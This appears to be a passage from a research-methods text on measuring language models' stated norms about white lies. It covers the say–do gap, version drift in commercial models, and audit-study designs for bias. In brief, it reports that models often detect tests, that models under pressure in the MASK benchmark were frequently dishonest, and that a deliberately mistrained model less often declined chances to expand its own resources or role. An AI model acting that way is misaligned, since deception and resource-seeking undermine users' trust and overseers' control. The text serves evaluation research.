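*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with a different kind of question. It uses the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions are the best guide to what they will do, and that those intentions depend on their attitude to the act, the expectations of others, and how much control they seem to have. Questionnaires based on the theory specify the target, action, context and time. One item in the paper is about intending to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item is about being cautious in general. For white lies, a specific item might be "If a friend shows me her novel, I intend to tell her what I think of it."

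The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and four tasks like those in *The Personality Illusion*. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in one condition and in separate conversations in the other. For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and asked about two opposing policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. This gave about 54 observations per model and task. The table shows the correlations between the specific self-reports and behaviour.

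| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to the user | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation over the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the roughly 0.47 found between intentions and behaviour in people. Specific questions predicted behaviour much better than the Big Five traits, the best of which reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on those tasks, with every interval including zero.

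Moving the task to a separate conversation removed much of the benefit. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. For giving in to the user, the models' self-reports were fairly stable between conditions (0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). The questionnaire had evidently changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, since models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it.

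A researcher could easily produce the same effect with white lies by asking a model for a thank-you note just after it has said that lying is wrong. If the note is honest, that may show only that the model is staying consistent with its earlier answer. It might still write a flattering note for a user who never asked about ethics.

The two results that remained after separation need careful interpretation. The honesty task concerned confidence in factual answers, so the 0.53 can't be applied to sparing a friend's feelings. For word associations the relationship was reversed, with stronger intentions to avoid bias accompanying more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. Still, anyone relying on the model's stated intentions would have predicted the opposite behavior.

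These correlations also differ from those of Contreras, who tested whether models that call themselves more cautious than others behave more cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether one model behaves more cautiously under the settings in which it reports more caution. Neither correlation shows whether a model acts as it says across many situations, which is what someone studying a single model's norms usually wants to know.

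### Where the gap comes from

Some of the gap between stated norms and behavior comes from using questionnaires designed for people. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire ranked the values of eight open models similarly (0.74). The longer version agreed much less (0.31) with the probabilities the models gave to various replies to real users' questions. It was obvious what the questionnaire items measured, and the models answered less consistently when the researchers disguised the items. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which of the same replies they would rate as close to their own thinking. That rating is also a self-report, though, so it doesn't show that the questionnaire predicts what people do.

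The answer options also affect how well stated norms predict choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract and then choose between actions in dilemmas. When both tasks forced a choice, the value rankings from the two tasks correlated at about 0.2 for one large Llama model. When the abstract comparisons also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers ranked the values using only the remaining answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed the same options, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because they so often declined to take a side. Forced choice can therefore make a model look inconsistent on questions where it has no settled preference.

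The direction of the gap between models' self-reports and their behavior varies across studies. In STAR, models described themselves as less impulsive than their advice suggested. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), models often reported more emotion-driven impulsivity than they showed in concrete scenarios.

Better questions and tasks would probably narrow the gap between what models say and what they do, but some of it seems to come from the models themselves. The best evidence is from *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), which used activation steering. This method adds a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal state while it produces an answer. Researchers can add the same numbers when the model fills in a questionnaire and when it plays a game, which removes one difference between the two settings.

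The researchers built some additions from descriptions of risk-loving people and others from the model's own choices in a game. Across four small open models, the additions built from descriptions clearly shifted self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Those built from choices shifted behaviour in all 16 tests but had weak, inconsistent effects on self-reports. Combining the two kinds with opposite signs often made a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

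The additions built from choices in one game also kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. These models may therefore have no general tendency towards risk that a questionnaire could measure. The result covers one trait in small models, and larger models could differ. But it is consistent with the finding that most of the 11 models lost their coherence when the conversation changed.

Human inconsistency is a useful benchmark, since a chatbot's stated norms shouldn't be expected to predict its behavior perfectly either. But the causes may differ. A person who believes in honesty may lie to a friend about a scarf because telling her the truth in person would be embarrassing. A model drafting a note to the friend doesn't face that embarrassment, so its inconsistency is better explained by the change of context from answering a question about norms to writing a note.

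### Adding conduct to a study of norms

A study of white lies should test the model's behaviour in the same situation that the question describes. If the researcher asks whether it is acceptable to tell a friend that her bad novel is good, the matching test is a message from a user who has just read a friend's bad novel and wants to know what to say to her. The researcher should send this message in a separate conversation with memory off and word it like an ordinary request, since models often detect tests.

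If the researcher wants to study the model's own white lies, she also has to establish what it would say without a reason to flatter. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what models say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. No model in its main results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, though those models are now old. For the novel, the researcher can ask for an assessment in one conversation and have the novel's author ask for one in another. Praise given to the author counts as a white lie only if the first assessment was less favorable.

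Many replies will be less than frank without being false. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) gives the example of telling a friend that a poem "wasn't terrible", and notes that people may also praise the parts they liked and leave out the rest. The codebook needs a category for such replies. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses models' choices of polite phrases to estimate how much weight the models give to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be either.

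People who don't know the model's stated answer should score the replies, or at least check a random sample of a model judge's scores. The results then need both measures for every situation, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Situation | Says the lie is acceptable | Advises a user to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| A haircut that can't be undone | 35% | 80% |
| A hideous scarf, already a gift | 30% | 85% |
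| A dull wedding speech, the night before | 20% | 60% |
| A bad novel, about to go to publishers | 5% | 20% |
| A hopeless café, before the friend invests | 2% | 5% |

The two columns correlate at 0.98, so the model's answers predict very well which lies it will recommend. But on average it approves of the lie in 18% of runs and recommends it in 50%. A researcher who reported only the correlation would conclude that the model does as it says. The averages alone would not show how closely its advice follows the distinctions it states. Neither figure supports the claim that the model follows a norm against white lies. To claim that it values honesty, the researcher would need the same comparison for other kinds of dishonesty.

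## Version drift: when the model behind a name changes

Suppose a researcher finds in March that a chatbot rejects white lies in 80% of runs, and a colleague who repeats her study in September gets 55%. One of them may have made a mistake, or the company may have changed the model between the two studies. Version drift is any change over time in the responses researchers get under the same model name.

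Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. They found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), however, found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 were largely consistent when tested for 18 biases in managerial decisions.

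### Served differently, replaced or retired

A company can change how it serves a model without changing the model's parameters, as Anthropic did on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter. A company can also replace the model behind a name, as Google did on 8 October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Finally, a company can retire a model, so that requests for it fail.

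*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini 2026) uses "version drift" only for changes in how a company serves a model, and "product drift" for replacing or retiring one. The broader sense of version drift also includes replacement, because a researcher who requests the old name still gets answers and may not notice that another model wrote them. Google disclosed its switch in a changelog, not in the model's responses. Retirement is easier to notice, but no one can then repeat the study.

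### What a name protects

How much can change without the researcher's knowledge depends on how she reaches the model.

| Access | What the company can still change |
|---|---|
| Chatbot website or app | The model, system prompt, reasoning, search tools and filters |
| Undated model name | Usually the model itself, and how the company serves it |
| Dated identifier | How the company serves the model, and when it retires it |
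| Open weights on the researcher's own machine | Nothing |

Companies often reassign undated model names to newer models. Four of the six companies whose documents Facchini examined describe such names, and Mistral states that changes can affect their users without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues used such a name to test ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

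A model name without a date can still refer to a fixed version. Anthropic documents the undated names of its Claude 4.6 models as fixed snapshots, according to the supplement to Huang's yes-no study, and the dated version that some researchers assume is the fixed one doesn't exist. Researchers therefore have to check each company's documentation.

A dated identifier is meant to fix the model but not how the company serves it. OpenAI says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output. Anthropic promises not to change the model behind a fixed name, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

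The strongest protection comes from open weights, which are model parameters that a company publishes for anyone to download. A researcher who stores a copy can run the same model in ten years, and no company can retire it. This works only if she runs the model herself. DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.1 model, but in May 2026 the hosting company Together AI removed the model from the shared service that Facchini had used.

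Even with open weights, the hardware and software can affect the results. When Kaplan ran one unmodified open model on different server instances, its scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points. Some researchers also want to study a closed model because it is the one the public uses, and open weights can't help them.

### One dated identifier, a year apart

Facchini tested how long an audit of a commercial model stays accurate. Acting as an investment fund, each model read a start-up pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's gender, origin and university. Every model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

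Of the four models in the first audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated identifier a year later. The prompt files from the two dates are byte-for-byte identical, so wording cannot explain any change in the answers.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua about €17,000 more than founders from less prestigious universities. A year later the premium was about €13,000. Measured in standard deviations of the amounts, the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and it was 0.38 when Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later. A premium for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero.

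The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as an independent observation. If each call counts separately, the fall in the education premium is statistically significant. But the profiles used only 36 names, and in Facchini's stricter tests, which treat the names as the independent units, no single change is significant after correction for multiple testing. The two years do differ in a joint test of all nine measured effects (p = 0.005). With so few units, however, joint tests can produce too many false positives, and Facchini applied a bootstrap correction only to the single effects. The overall pattern probably changed, but the size of any one change is uncertain.

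The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have served the model differently or replaced it without saying so, and the 2025 records don't show which model answered. Facchini ran the audit only once in 2025, so the data can't show how much the results varied from week to week then.

### Retired models and their successors

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available for the same audit. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, Mistral retired its model a day earlier, and Together AI had already withdrawn DeepSeek's. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 the following January.

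Companies' stated notice periods for generally available models range from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral state six months, but each gave only three for the models in the study. Anthropic states 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable models. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model. Peer review can easily take longer than any of these periods, so a paper's readers may be unable to test the model it describes.

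Facchini also audited the models that replaced the originals. The table compares the education premium in each pair, first in standard deviations and then in euros.

| Company | Original (SD) | Successor (SD) | Original (€) | Successor (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

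All the successor models favoured elite founders, but whether the bias grew depends on the measure. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's nearly doubled in euros and fell slightly in standard deviations. The OpenAI models were tested on the same day, but the other pairs were tested a year apart, so their differences may include changes in how the companies served their models.

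The bias also took a different form in DeepSeek's new model. The gap between the funding rates of elite and other founders rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among funded founders, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the new model was fairer.

### What carries over to norms

The measured changes in investment decisions don't predict how much answers about white lies will shift, because investment decisions are conduct rather than statements about norms. The findings about model names, notice and retirement still apply, because they don't depend on what the researcher asks.

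It is less clear whether a stance would keep its direction across models, as the education premium did. Facchini attributes that persistence to similar training data, in which investors typically reward an elite education. Models also learn about white lies from similar text, but companies write explicit rules about honesty and revise them. A new rule could reverse a stance more easily than it could remove a preference that nobody intended. Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases suggests that a new release can agree with different users than its predecessor did.

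In a possible parallel to the DeepSeek result, a successor model might stop calling white lies acceptable but still draft them for users. Researchers who update a study should therefore remeasure both the model's conduct and its stated norms.

### One bias changed and another did not

Huang found a change over a much shorter period in Claude Sonnet 4.6, although its identifier stayed the same. Huang asked the model matched questions in June and August 2026 with its reasoning off. Its measured bias towards certain option positions roughly halved in seven weeks, from −0.176 to −0.091. The measured shift in its answers between "approve" and "oppose" versions of a question was −0.273 both times.

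The estimate for position rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons also found falls of between 41% and 48%. The model also began refusing the two vet dilemmas, and at the low reasoning setting the share of runs in which it reasoned fell from 59% to zero. Huang could not identify the cause and found no notice from Anthropic.

A researcher who checked only the approve/oppose measure would have concluded that the model had not changed. Checks for drift therefore need to cover every quantity the study reports. If the main result is the share of runs that reject white lies, a stable response to reversed options is little evidence that this share has stayed the same.

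Drift can also distort a comparison within one study. In Huang's main experiment, maximum reasoning nearly removed Sonnet 4.6's position effect, but Huang collected the maximum-reasoning data about two weeks after the rest. Some of the apparent effect of reasoning could therefore be due to drift. Alternating between conditions during data collection avoids this problem.

### A month of chatbot judgments

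Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested chatbots through their ordinary websites. Twice a day for 30 days, five configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. They also scored 15 hypothetical reforms, for a total of 16,500 judgments. Because these judgments concern consequences, they are closer to moral questions than investment amounts are.

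For the Claude and Gemini configurations, scores for the same action 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Scores from different models on the same day usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88. On this evidence, switching chatbots changes a judgment more than waiting 25 days does. The exceptions were two reasoning settings of Claude Opus 5, which differed by only 0.38, and Mistral, whose difference over 25 days reached about 1.0.

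Drift accounts for less than half of the 0.46 to 0.62 difference. Two runs on the same day with identical prompts differed by 0.27 to 0.39 for these configurations. From one day to the next, the difference rose by 0.08 to 0.20 across all five. Vasilyev thinks the likely cause is item order, which changed every day but stayed the same within a day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14, except for Mistral. Comparing same-day repeats with runs from the next day would have made an effect of item order look like rapid drift.

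The slow average growth also hid abrupt changes. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its website. The chatbot's confidence in its scores of presidential actions fell from about 4.1 to 2.9 out of 5, and its comments on them almost tripled in length. The website showed the change mainly as a renamed option.

Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, but on six days it gave August. On those days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested, which suggests Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

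There was no such clue with Claude Opus 5. On five days between 15 and 21 September, its scores moved towards zero and its confidence fell. The share of actions it scored at exactly zero rose to 8% at one reasoning setting and 14% at the other, from 2.5% or less on other days. A researcher who had interviewed Opus 5 only on 18 September would have described it as unusually cautious. The episode ended when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev picked out these days only after seeing the data, which makes a chance finding more likely, but all the days before the release still differed significantly from all the later ones on 11 of 12 measures.

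### Telling drift from noise

An apparent change means little until the researcher knows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how often the same version gave different answers to the same question, and Kaplan reports their rates as 2.8% and 7.0%. Kaplan expands this check into a full procedure, which starts by asking an unchanged model every question twice. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise.

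The next step is to state the smallest detectable change. For a test at the 5% level that should detect a real change 80% of the time, this is

smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two dates. Suppose the researcher asks the white-lie question in the same 20 forms in March and September, and the 20 differences in approval rate have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 20/√20, or 4.5 points, so the smallest change she can reliably detect is about 12.5 points. Halving that would take four times as many forms.

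If approval falls by 4 points, she can't report that the model is unchanged. The 90% interval runs from a fall of 11.4 points to a rise of 3.4, so a fall of up to about 11 points could have gone undetected. Kaplan calls this limit an equivalence bound, and readers can use it to see how large a change "no drift detected" rules out.

In Kaplan's tests, 30 questions with six wordings each could detect a change as small as about 3 points when a model gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time. When its answers were more mixed, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. Whether white lies are acceptable is contested, so a study of them will probably need more questions or wordings than a study of torture.

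Repeats on a single day may not be enough, because a service can behave unusually for several days, as Opus 5 did. Results can also shift within a single run. In Facchini's audit, the education premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.27 in the first half of the September run to 0.42 in the second half, so its fall from 0.34 to 0.17 over five weeks may not be drift. Spreading the repeats over several days in March and again in September gives a better estimate of ordinary variation.

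Fixed control questions help a researcher locate the cause of a change. She can include some that the model answers firmly, such as whether torturing someone for fun is wrong. If those answers change too, she should first suspect her own software or a broad change in the service. Firm answers can hide small shifts, so she also needs contested questions on other topics. As another check, she can send all the questions to an open model on her own machine. If its answers also change, the problem is probably in her procedure.

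A model judge can also drift. Kaplan points out that a judge's errors largely cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. A researcher who scored her March answers in March and her September answers in September can't assume the errors were the same. She should keep the original answers and have the same judge score both sets together, in mixed order.

Whether a researcher can detect a change in a model may depend on whether its reasoning is turned on. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice that was 75% harmful, then tested whether it declined chances to expand its own resources or role. Compared with a version trained on correct advice, it declined 30 points less often with reasoning off, but only about 1 point less often with reasoning on, a difference too small to detect. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in small open models, so it may not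 resemble the effects of companies' updates. Where a model allows both settings, a researcher should still test both before reporting that it hasn't changed.

### Which findings can outlive a model

Percentages, refusal rates, the exact size of a bias and the ranking of several models describe the models as they were on the date of measurement. Any of these results can change while the models' names stay the same.

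A finding is more likely to last if it holds for models from several companies and then for their successors. The education premium was positive in all 16 of Facchini's runs on the original pitch, but its direction was not completely reliable. When Facchini tried six models on six pitches, the premium was clearly present in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The hypotheses about drift were written after the first two rounds of data, so the premium's persistence across models still needs a test planned in advance.

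For white lies, the equivalent would be a claim such as "models from five companies, and the models that replaced them, leaned against lying to spare a friend's feelings". It gives a direction without a size, and researchers can test it on each new release. Findings about method can also last. Because option order can change an answer, there is still good reason to vary it, even though the size of the effect in last year's models is no guide to its size in this year's.

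Measurements from a single date remain useful as a baseline if the researcher saves the prompts, settings and complete answers. Researchers can then send the same prompts to a newer model and compare the answers. After the company retires the original model, nobody can collect more answers from it.

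## What audit studies teach about design

How often a model accepts a white lie varies with the wording, the settings, who is asking and the date. The difference between two such rates is often more stable, provided the researcher measures both in the same way on the same day. Social scientists have measured such differences for decades in audit studies of how employers, landlords and lawyers treat people. Researchers can use the same designs to study language models, but they will face several of the same problems.

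### Inferring a rule from treatment

A correspondence audit is an audit study in which researchers send people matched written applications. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with almost 5,000 fictitious CVs. Most employers received four CVs, a stronger pair and a weaker pair. In each pair, one CV chosen at random carried a name typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a name typical of white Americans, such as Emily Walsh.

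Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the researchers assigned names to the CVs at random, differences between the CVs can't explain the gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan inferred the employers' rule from how they treated applicants, without asking the employers about it. The employers' own statements would have been a poor guide, because the 29% that described themselves in their advertisements as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated Black applicants no more favourably than the others did.

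Earlier researchers had sent trained actors to job interviews. In some of those studies, trainers told the actors about discrimination beforehand, so the actors might have behaved in ways that produced the expected result. Written applications remove that risk. Fixed prompts also remove it in studies of models, but a researcher who improvises follow-up questions might, like the actors, produce the result she expects.

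This approach suits the study of norms because a norm specifies which facts make a difference. If a model accepts a white lie less often when the friend has asked for the truth, the request affects its verdicts, whether or not its explanations mention it. If it accepts the same lie less often from a man than from a woman, it is applying a rule it would probably reject if asked.

### Levels and contrasts

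Suppose a researcher describes a white lie told by a woman or by a man, changes nothing else, and counts how often the model accepts it. She repeats this with three wordings and gets these invented results:

| Wording | A woman lies | A man lies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell a white lie" | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| "Lie" | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| "Deceive" | 25% | 33% | −8 points |

Changing "tell a white lie" to "lie" lowers both percentages (the levels) by 30 points but leaves the gap between them (the contrast) at 8 points. Two research teams that used different wordings would disagree about whether the model accepts white lies but agree that it is more lenient with women.

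The acceptance rate for wording w and liar l can be written as

P(w, l) = a + f(w) + g(l) + h(w, l)

where a is the overall average, f is the effect of the wording, g is the effect of the liar, and h is their interaction, meaning any extra effect of a particular combination. When the researcher subtracts the man's rate from the woman's within one wording, a and f cancel. If h is zero, what remains is the effect of the liar. A general tendency to answer "no" therefore does no harm to the contrast, as long as it lowers both rates equally.

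With "deceive", h is not zero, and the contrast reverses. Perhaps the word suggests an affair, and the model judges women more harshly for that. The average of the three gaps, 2.7 points, doesn't describe any of the wordings. The researcher has to report each gap separately and can't claim that the model is more lenient with women in general.

A contrast can also be stable on one scale and not on another. In Chicago, Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates were 8.06% and 5.40%, and in Boston they were 11.63% and 7.76%. White-sounding names received about 1.5 times as many callbacks in both cities, but the gap was 2.7 points in Chicago and 3.9 in Boston. (The published table gives 4.05 for Boston, which doesn't match its own rates.)

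The choice between percentage points and odds ratios matters most when acceptance rates are near 0% or 100%. In the first two rows of the white-lie table, the odds of acceptance (acceptances divided by rejections) are about 1.4 times as high for the woman as for the man. If a very mild wording raised her rate to 97%, the same ratio would put his at about 96%. A researcher who looked only at percentage points would think that the leniency toward her had almost disappeared.

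In their medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave the same pain cases to 24 configurations of 17 models and varied only the patient's race and sex. Depending on the configuration, the white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Yet none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction for multiple testing. That doesn't prove equal treatment, because the opioid estimates were imprecise. In a smaller first study, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 points.

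A contrast between female and male liars can support the claim "this model treats the liar's sex as irrelevant", but not "this model's stance is that white lies are wrong". The second claim is about a level, and the contrast is zero both for a model that accepts every white lie and for one that rejects every white lie.

### Two early audits of language models

Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for a bicycle the person was selling or what starting salary to propose. They combined 42 prompt templates with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times, which gave 168,000 responses. GPT-4's answers were generally most favourable for names associated with white men and least favourable for those associated with Black women.

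The templates came in three versions. One gave little background, another added details such as the bicycle's make and model, and the third also included a relevant number, such as its estimated value. The number removed the gap between names in most scenarios, while the other details sometimes widened it and sometimes narrowed it. The effect of the name therefore depended on the prompt, and a team that had always supplied a number would have found little bias.

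In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, including interview transcripts, and replaced names, pronouns and other clues to race and sex. Eight models then scored each candidate. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones.

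To check whether the pattern depended on the prompt, Gaebler and colleagues produced four new wordings by translating the prompt into a foreign language and back. They also removed the interview transcripts, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, and told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. The pattern persisted in all of these tests, which used GPT-3.5.

The two studies used different tasks, names, models and outcomes, so comparing them can't show which difference reversed the result. Their models are also old. Still, the two studies together are a good reason not to describe a model as "biased against women" or "biased towards women" without naming the task.

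### Names carry more than one signal

A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in Massachusetts birth records that, among girls with the names they had used, 91.7% of white girls had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% of Black girls. Employers might therefore have been reacting to class.

If the class explanation were right, names more common among children of less educated mothers should have received fewer callbacks within each racial group. The correlations went slightly the other way in all four groups of names, though none was statistically significant. With nine names or fewer per group, this is only weak evidence against the class explanation.

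Callback rates also vary a lot between individual names. Employers called back 7.9% of applicants named Emily and 9.6% of those named Ebony, so an audit with only those two names would have found an advantage for the Black applicant. With only Brad (15.9%) and Rasheed (3.0%), it would have found a fivefold advantage for the white applicant. Much of this variation is probably chance, as there were only about 200 CVs for each woman's name and 70 for each man's. Using several names per group makes the result depend less on any one name.

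An audit study needs to vary surnames as well as first names. Haim and colleagues used 40 first names, but gave everyone in the Black groups the surname Washington and everyone in the white groups the surname Becker. If GPT-4 responded to "Washington" for a reason unrelated to race, the effect would appear with every first name and look like a consistent racial bias. Their comparison of women with men doesn't have this problem, because both had the same surnames.

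Researchers also need a manipulation check, which tests whether the decision-maker picks up the intended signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in Chicago about each name and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many did not identify as Black. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each candidate's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

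A model can pass this check without the signal affecting its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with Chilean surnames. When asked to guess social status from a surname, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but it scored otherwise identical applications almost the same. Five of the eight models met a preset standard for practically equal treatment. The study also included rare surnames without elite associations, to separate the effect of status from that of rarity.

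A further safeguard is a placebo comparison between names within one group, where the group can't explain any difference. Gillani and Baig (2026) planned such a test in advance in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* Seven models, six of them small open ones, repeatedly chose among five fictitious doctors whose patient ratings, fees, names and other details varied at random. The models chose women 2.5 percentage points more often than men, and doctors with Hispanic, South Asian or Black names 1.3 to 2.9 points more often than those with white names.

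But the placebo test failed. Its test statistic was 370, when it would average about 30 if names within a group made no difference. Gillani and Baig therefore advise against reading the group effects as precise estimates. They also treat each set of five doctors as the independent unit, so their confidence intervals leave out the variation between names. The advantage for women is probably the safer finding, since it averages over 20 women's and 20 men's first names, while each ethnic group had only eight.

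In questions about white lies, the simplest remedy is often to leave names out. A researcher interested in the liar's sex can write "a woman" and "a man", although a model may respond more carefully to an explicit label than to a name. A researcher who uses names should choose several for each sex and check whether the model gives "Anna" and "Laura" the same verdict before interpreting a gap between "Anna" and "Mark".

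### Many templates, crossed factors and matched pairs

A finding from one template may hold only for that template. Haim and colleagues reduced this risk by using 42 templates, and Facchini's repeated audit of investment decisions used six start-up pitches. A researcher who wants to generalise about white lies needs a range of them, such as lies about haircuts, novels and speeches, and should ideally draw them at random from a larger collection. If she writes only the cases that come to mind, she may choose those where she expects a gap.

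A researcher can study several features at once with a factorial design, which uses every combination of their values. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) explains the method with an experiment on lawyers. Each of 96 California lawyers received an email from a fictitious client charged with drunk driving. The emails signalled the client's race, sex and income, with two versions of each, and 12 lawyers received each of the eight (2³) combinations.

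The main effect of race is the average reply rate across the four combinations with a white client minus the average across the four with a Black client. Lawyers answered 18 of 48 emails from white clients and 9 of 48 from Black clients, a difference of about 19 percentage points. The emails also signalled income, with high and low incomes equally common in both groups, so class is a less likely explanation for the difference than it would be if the names alone had signalled it.

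The design can also show whether race and income interact. The racial gap was 25 points for low-income clients and 12.5 for high-income ones. With only 12 lawyers per combination, that difference could easily be due to chance.

An audit of white lies could cross four features in the same way: the liar's sex, whether the friend asked for the truth, the wording, and the order of the answer options. With two levels of each feature, this gives 16 versions, and every run helps estimate all four main effects. The design also shows whether the effect of the liar's sex depends on the wording, which a study with only one wording cannot do.

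Researchers can measure trade-offs by using features with several levels. Gillani and Baig compared the effects of doctors' characteristics with the effect of the fee, and found that a woman's name was worth a fee reduction of about $12.50. The same method could show how much harm a lie has to prevent before a model accepts it as often as the truth. That would be evidence of how honesty compares with the model's other priorities, which researchers need in order to make claims about its values.

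Matched pairs make contrasts more precise. Suppose a researcher has a model rate 50 lies, each told once by a woman and once by a man. If she used different lies for the two groups, differences between the lies would add noise. By taking the difference within each pair, she removes everything the two versions share. The variance of that difference is

s²(woman) + s²(man) − 2r × s(woman) × s(man)

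where s is the standard deviation of the ratings across lies and r is the correlation between the two sets. If both standard deviations are 2 and r is 0.9, the standard error of the average gap falls from 0.40 with unmatched lies to 0.13 with matched ones. Young and Matthews went further and also matched the random seed where they compared patients.

### When the unseen facts vary

Employers judge applicants partly on qualities that a CV doesn't show. Even if those qualities are equal on average in two groups, they may vary more in one group than in the other, and matching applicants can't remove this problem. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman identified it in 1993. In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), Heckman concluded that audits can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists.

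Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), sets out the argument formally. In a simplified version, an employer calls an applicant back if the visible quality X plus the unseen quality exceeds a threshold c. If the unseen quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the callback rate is

P(callback) = Φ((X − c)/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Suppose all the CVs are one unit below the threshold, and s is 1 for white applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants. Only applicants with unusually good unseen qualities get a call, and more of those are in the group that varies more. The callback rates are 15.9% and 10.6%.

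White applicants therefore get 1.5 times as many callbacks, the same ratio that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, even though the employer doesn't penalize applicants for race. If the CVs are instead one unit above the threshold, 84.1% of white applicants and 89.4% of Black applicants get callbacks, and the audit appears to show discrimination against white applicants.

Neumark's remedy is to vary the visible quality. In the formula, raising X by one unit changes Φ's argument more when s is small. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio of the two standard deviations by comparing how strongly callbacks respond to better CVs in each group, and then estimate any penalty separately. This assumes that a given improvement raises employers' opinion of both groups equally, which researchers can partly check with data on several qualifications.

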